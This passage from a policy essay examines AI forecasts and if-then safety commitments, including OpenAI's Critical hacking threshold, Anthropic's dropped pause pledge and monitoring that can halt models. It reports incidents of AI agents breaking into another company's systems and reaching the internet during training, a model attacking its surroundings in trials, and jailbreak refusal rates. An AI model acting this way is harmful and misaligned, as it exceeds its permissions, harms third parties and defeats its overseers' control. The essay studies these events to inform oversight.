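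| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |

The milestones differ, and a superhuman researcher is harder to build than an automated coder, so the last revision is even larger than it looks. The forecasters were right to change their minds in public when the evidence changed. But forecasts that can move by more than a year within three months are, like the surveys of researchers, a poor basis for any plan that needs an exact date.

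Lifland and colleagues supported the new date with several calculations, most of which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. These calculations are less independent than they appear, because many rely on data from Anthropic and the group names METR's report as the biggest influence on its views. If the benchmark index exaggerates real progress, several of the calculations will be wrong in the same direction.

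Other people who follow AI closely also expect rapid change. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the default rather than a possibility.

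### Observations that would separate the two forecasts

More high scores on coding tests would tell us little, because both camps can accept them. Other observations would be more useful.

| What to observe in 2027 | Result that favours *AI 2027* | Result that favours *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of models from all developers | It keeps accelerating well beyond twice its earlier rate | It settles near the present rate or falls back |
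| Role of human researchers | A company could replace them all without losing speed | Progress slows sharply when people stop choosing the experiments |
| Tasks that no computer can mark | AI improves at them almost as fast as at coding | AI falls further behind on them |
| Work outside AI companies | Employers hand over whole occupations soon after AI can do them | Employers take years to reorganise, even with capable AI |

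The first three rows test whether research can accelerate itself, and the fourth tests how quickly the results spread. The answers may differ, since an AI company could automate its research in 2027 while hospitals and courts carried on much as before. Kokotajlo would then have been right about research inside AI companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right, for a while, about the slow spread of AI elsewhere.

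A deliberate pause by the leading companies would spoil the test, since slow progress during a pause wouldn't show that fast progress was impossible. *AI 2027* has an AI outperforming the best human coders by March 2027, which anyone can check within months of METR's report. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of change over decades is much harder to refute in a single year. They could make it easier to judge by stating how fast AI research would have to go for them to give it up.

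## Committing in advance to act on AI warning signs

Forecasts of AI shift too much for a government to rely on them in deciding when to act. People can instead agree beforehand on what would count as a warning and what they will do if they see one. In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to take a stated measure if an AI model turns out to have a stated capability.

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes the usual form of these commitments. If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay releasing or even developing the model until the safeguards are in place. Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023. He is married to the president of Anthropic and through her has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose commitments he discusses.

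If-then commitments are worded like the if-and-then argument that Nordmann criticised, in which the writer goes on as though the "if" were already true. A company that makes an if-then commitment, however, has to test whether the "if" is true. Until a model reaches the stated capability, the company has to do little beyond this testing and some preparation.

People who disagree about the future can therefore accept the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will expect the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks such models are decades away, or impossible, will expect the company to spend a little on tests and otherwise carry on as before.

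### Naming a capability and testing for it

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He suggests acting if a model could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably withheld such advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't store the model that securely should not keep it.

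Nobody can test for this capability directly, because volunteers would have to make and release a weapon. Researchers could give novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model's help, but such studies are slow and expensive. Testers mostly ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which are much easier than guiding a novice through a real project. A model that answers badly probably can't guide a novice well either, but good answers don't prove that it could help someone whose experiment keeps failing. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, which means requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near.

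He limits the method to dangers that people can feasibly prevent. It suits a few large catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, such as unfair hiring decisions. For those harms, noticing and correcting problems may work better.

### OpenAI's threshold for hacking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes such a commitment. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it meets five criteria. The capability must have an identifiable causal path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The capability must also be measurable, and the harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The causal path requirement is close to the definition of a credible threat that worked for mirror bacteria.

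Hacking is one of three such capabilities, and Critical is the higher of its two thresholds.

| Step | What OpenAI specified |
|---|---|
| Capability | Finding security flaws and carrying out cyberattacks |
| Test | Automated tests with warning scores set beforehand, and expert investigation where needed |
| Threshold | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
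| Measure | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

A high test score does not trigger the measure automatically. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. The company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

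The "then" part of the commitment was also unfinished, because in April 2025 OpenAI had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Halting development is a sensible default in the meantime, but it is also the most expensive measure for a company, so OpenAI would have a strong incentive to find an alternative when a halt was required.

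For AI that improves itself, one version of the Critical threshold is met when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which is well short of this threshold, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI models will soon be able to disable hospital computers, doing €1 billion of damage. Protecting the hospitals would cost €100 million and prevent all of the damage. The government can pay now, or wait a year for tests that will show whether the danger is real.

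Paying now to protect the hospitals costs €100 million whether or not the danger is real. If the government waits and the warning comes in time, it pays only in the one case in five where the danger is real, so the expected cost is €20 million, an average saving of €80 million.

But the protection might not be ready in time. Let q be the chance that a real danger does its damage before the government has protected the hospitals. The expected cost of waiting, in millions of euros, is then

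0.2 × [(1 − q) × 100 + q × 1,000] = 20 + 180q

The expected cost of waiting equals the cost of acting now when q, the chance of being too late, is about 44 per cent. If q is higher, the government should act now, even though the danger is probably not real.

Unreliable tests do as much harm as late ones. Suppose the tests miss 20 per cent of real dangers, and the protection comes too late in 30 per cent of the cases they catch. The government then prevents the damage in only 56 per cent (0.8 × 0.7) of the cases where the danger is real, so q is 44 per cent and almost all the benefit of waiting is gone.

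The government could also spend €10 million now on plans, contracts and trained staff, which would let it protect the hospitals much faster. The table assumes that this reduces q from 60 to 10 per cent.

| Policy | Chance of being too late | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the hospitals now | None | €100 million |
| Wait without preparing | 60% | €128 million |
| Prepare, then wait | 10% | €48 million |

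The last row is the best case for if-then commitments. These commitments also partly address the Collingridge dilemma, because people choose and prepare the measure while control is still easy, then use it once they know more. Karnofsky hopes companies will treat their commitments as plans for hiring staff and developing safeguards. A company that announces a threshold but prepares nothing gets little of this benefit.

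Measures that require a new law need much more warning. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

### How much evidence to demand

A government that waits for strong evidence of a danger may not get it until the damage has happened, but if it acts on weak evidence, it may pay for protection that nobody needed. People who work on AI policy call this the evidence dilemma.

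Early rules may address the wrong danger, which is a good reason to demand more evidence. Karnofsky accepts that many of today's tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two of research, and that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of. A detailed law may be hard to change once a government has written it.

However, a high standard of evidence can delay action for a very long time, as it did with asbestos and leaded petrol. With AI, the models also change while scientists are studying them. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risks but found the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the newest models at the end of a year-long trial can complete tasks eight times as long as the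 tested models can.

In 2024 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out that a proposal for evidence-based policy closely resembled if-then commitments. The proposal's supporters wanted a blueprint that matched conditions that might arise in society, either capabilities or demonstrated harms, to possible policy responses. These triggers are very different, because responding to a capability lets a government act before anyone suffers instead of only preventing further cases after a harm has been demonstrated.

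The effect of an ambiguous test also depends on who has to provide the evidence. A developer can proceed if critics have to prove that its model is dangerous, but not if the developer has to show that the model is safe, as drug companies must for a new medicine. The second rule seems better for severe and irreversible harms. Someone would still have to judge how much evidence of safety is enough, because nobody will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability, according to Karnofsky.

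*Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests imagining the commitments people would have written in 2020, which might have called for a pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have now done these things, or nearly done them, and that companies should therefore pause. But nobody made that commitment in 2020, and someone choosing the conditions today can pick ones that have already occurred. The post is more convincing as a warning that people get used to each new capability and raise their threshold for alarm. Writing the threshold down prevents this only if the company can't easily change it.

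### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

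To meet the policy's third level, which mainly concerned chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic developed programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It activated these safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic explained that its thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also complained that governments had acted slowly, and feared that no company could provide the safeguards for the higher levels on its own. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable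 state hackers as "currently not possible". In a statement reported by Firstpost, it attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Ambiguity is a weak reason for dropping the pledge, because Anthropic had already been applying the safeguards in doubtful cases. Competition explains the change better, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to less careful rivals without making the world much safer.

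Karnofsky foresaw this problem. He suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause, which would let a company stop complying if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. But when several companies are only months apart, one of them can nearly always point to such a rival. OpenAI's clause is narrower, and lets the company relax its safeguards only after confirming that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

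In place of the pledge, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers considered this a broken commitment, and that some concluded such promises were worthless. The second conclusion is too strong, since the safeguards of 2025 exist partly because of the promise, and GovAI credits policies of this kind with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic kept the promise while it was manageable and dropped it before reaching the levels where it might have been very burdensome. Anyone relying on a voluntary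 commitment should expect other companies to do the same.

### A model reaches Critical

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It gradually allowed these runs again under tighter controls. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

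A few weeks later, the test results for Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing, came close to the threshold set in advance. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It acted before it was certain, which is how Karnofsky's buffer should work. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

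OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release and planned to give only selected testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first.

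OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, although its framework called for halting development until it had specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that some training and evaluation met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI arguably kept its promise, because it had specified the safeguards by the time it formally classified Astra as Critical. But a company that decides both when to classify a model as Critical and which safeguards are adequate can avoid ever having to halt fully. An outside body with access to the tests could have judged whether OpenAI should have classified Astra as Critical earlier.

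The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors users and restricts access, but the calculation shows why it couldn't rely on refusals alone. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

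On 20 September another advanced model used a configuration error to reach the internet during training. OpenAI suspended training for the rest of the month, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitoring model detected the incident and that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

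### Which measures followed a threshold

The reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave make it possible to sort most of the year's measures by what prompted them.

| Measure in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research runs that could reach the internet | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models for two weeks | Mainly the break-in |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of its new security requirements | Possible Critical capability |
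| OpenAI holds back its largest training run until 28 August | Both the break-in and Astra's capability |
| OpenAI limits access to Astra's hacking abilities | The Critical finding |
| OpenAI suspends training for the rest of September | The incident on 20 September |
| OpenAI trains its most advanced models without internet access | The incidents |
| Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

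The broadest pauses followed incidents, while the threshold mostly affected how OpenAI developed and released one model. But the effects of the incidents and the threshold can't be completely separated. In August OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, but in September it described the pause as a response to the break-in. It had also started strengthening its security before it knew how capable Astra was, so nobody can say how much it would have done because of the threshold alone.

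The threshold could not have prevented the break-in, because Astra was not involved and OpenAI had placed no other model at Critical. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have stopped the attack, but it had not applied them to this kind of testing. The framework's strictest requirements for models below Critical concerned release and large-scale internal use, but the harm came from an evaluation.

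The Critical threshold also measures what a model can do, but the incidents depended on what models did with abilities they already had. After the break-in, OpenAI designed a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of completing a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of the trials, and Astra never did. A company could set a threshold for this kind of behaviour too, but OpenAI developed this test only after seeing the harm.

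Small incidents can be useful warnings, and OpenAI learned a lot from these. But a government can't count on a small incident coming first, because the first clear sign of a dangerous capability might be a disaster. Thresholds are most valuable for such dangers, and the events of 2026 provide little evidence of how well thresholds would work in those cases.

OpenAI has also reduced the time it needs to respond. In August it aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a problem, and to pause the activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within another 30 minutes. The Insider reports that a newer system can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This makes q smaller for a model that misbehaves inside the company, but it doesn't shorten the months or years it may take to invent a new safeguard.

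### Proposals since October

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites. InfoCom reports that it built a large indexed collection of web content so that the models could still practise their tasks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that disconnecting data centres would be worthwhile for a company acting alone, because its research teams might have to move into the buildings. OpenAI evidently accepted the burden once it had a strong enough reason.

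OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Models must now pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by staff and then to public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a particular activity is safe. These changes require its researchers to provide evidence of safety before they proceed, though the company still judges that evidence itself.

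In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The company was delaying a model voluntarily nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei described such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so no one can infer from them what Anthropic will do next time.

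Amodei wants the law to enforce limits that voluntary promises could not. An expert agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block a company from training or releasing a model above them without matching improvements in safety. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. Such a law would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its pledge, at least among companies in the same country. The waiting period would also give testers time to study a model before it speeds up the next round of research, although two or three months would be too short for a long laboratory trial.

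A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed common safety standards under which companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Perplexity is a doubtful choice because, as OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges, it is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Such methods could make a model much better at hacking without changing its perplexity.

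Neither proposal is yet a complete if-then commitment. Amodei gave no values for the thresholds, and OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits. The companies agree that developers should have to justify crossing a threshold, but a regulator would still have to set the thresholds and choose the tests.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for a threshold, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race. He thinks that making the risk very small will require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. In the hospital example, he believes q is close to 1, because a warning a few months ahead is no use if the safeguards take years to develop. Karnofsky had conceded that if-then commitments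 would probably not be cautious enough for people who consider the risks huge and imminent. Settling this disagreement would require knowing how long it takes to make a superintelligent system safe, which capability tests don't measure.
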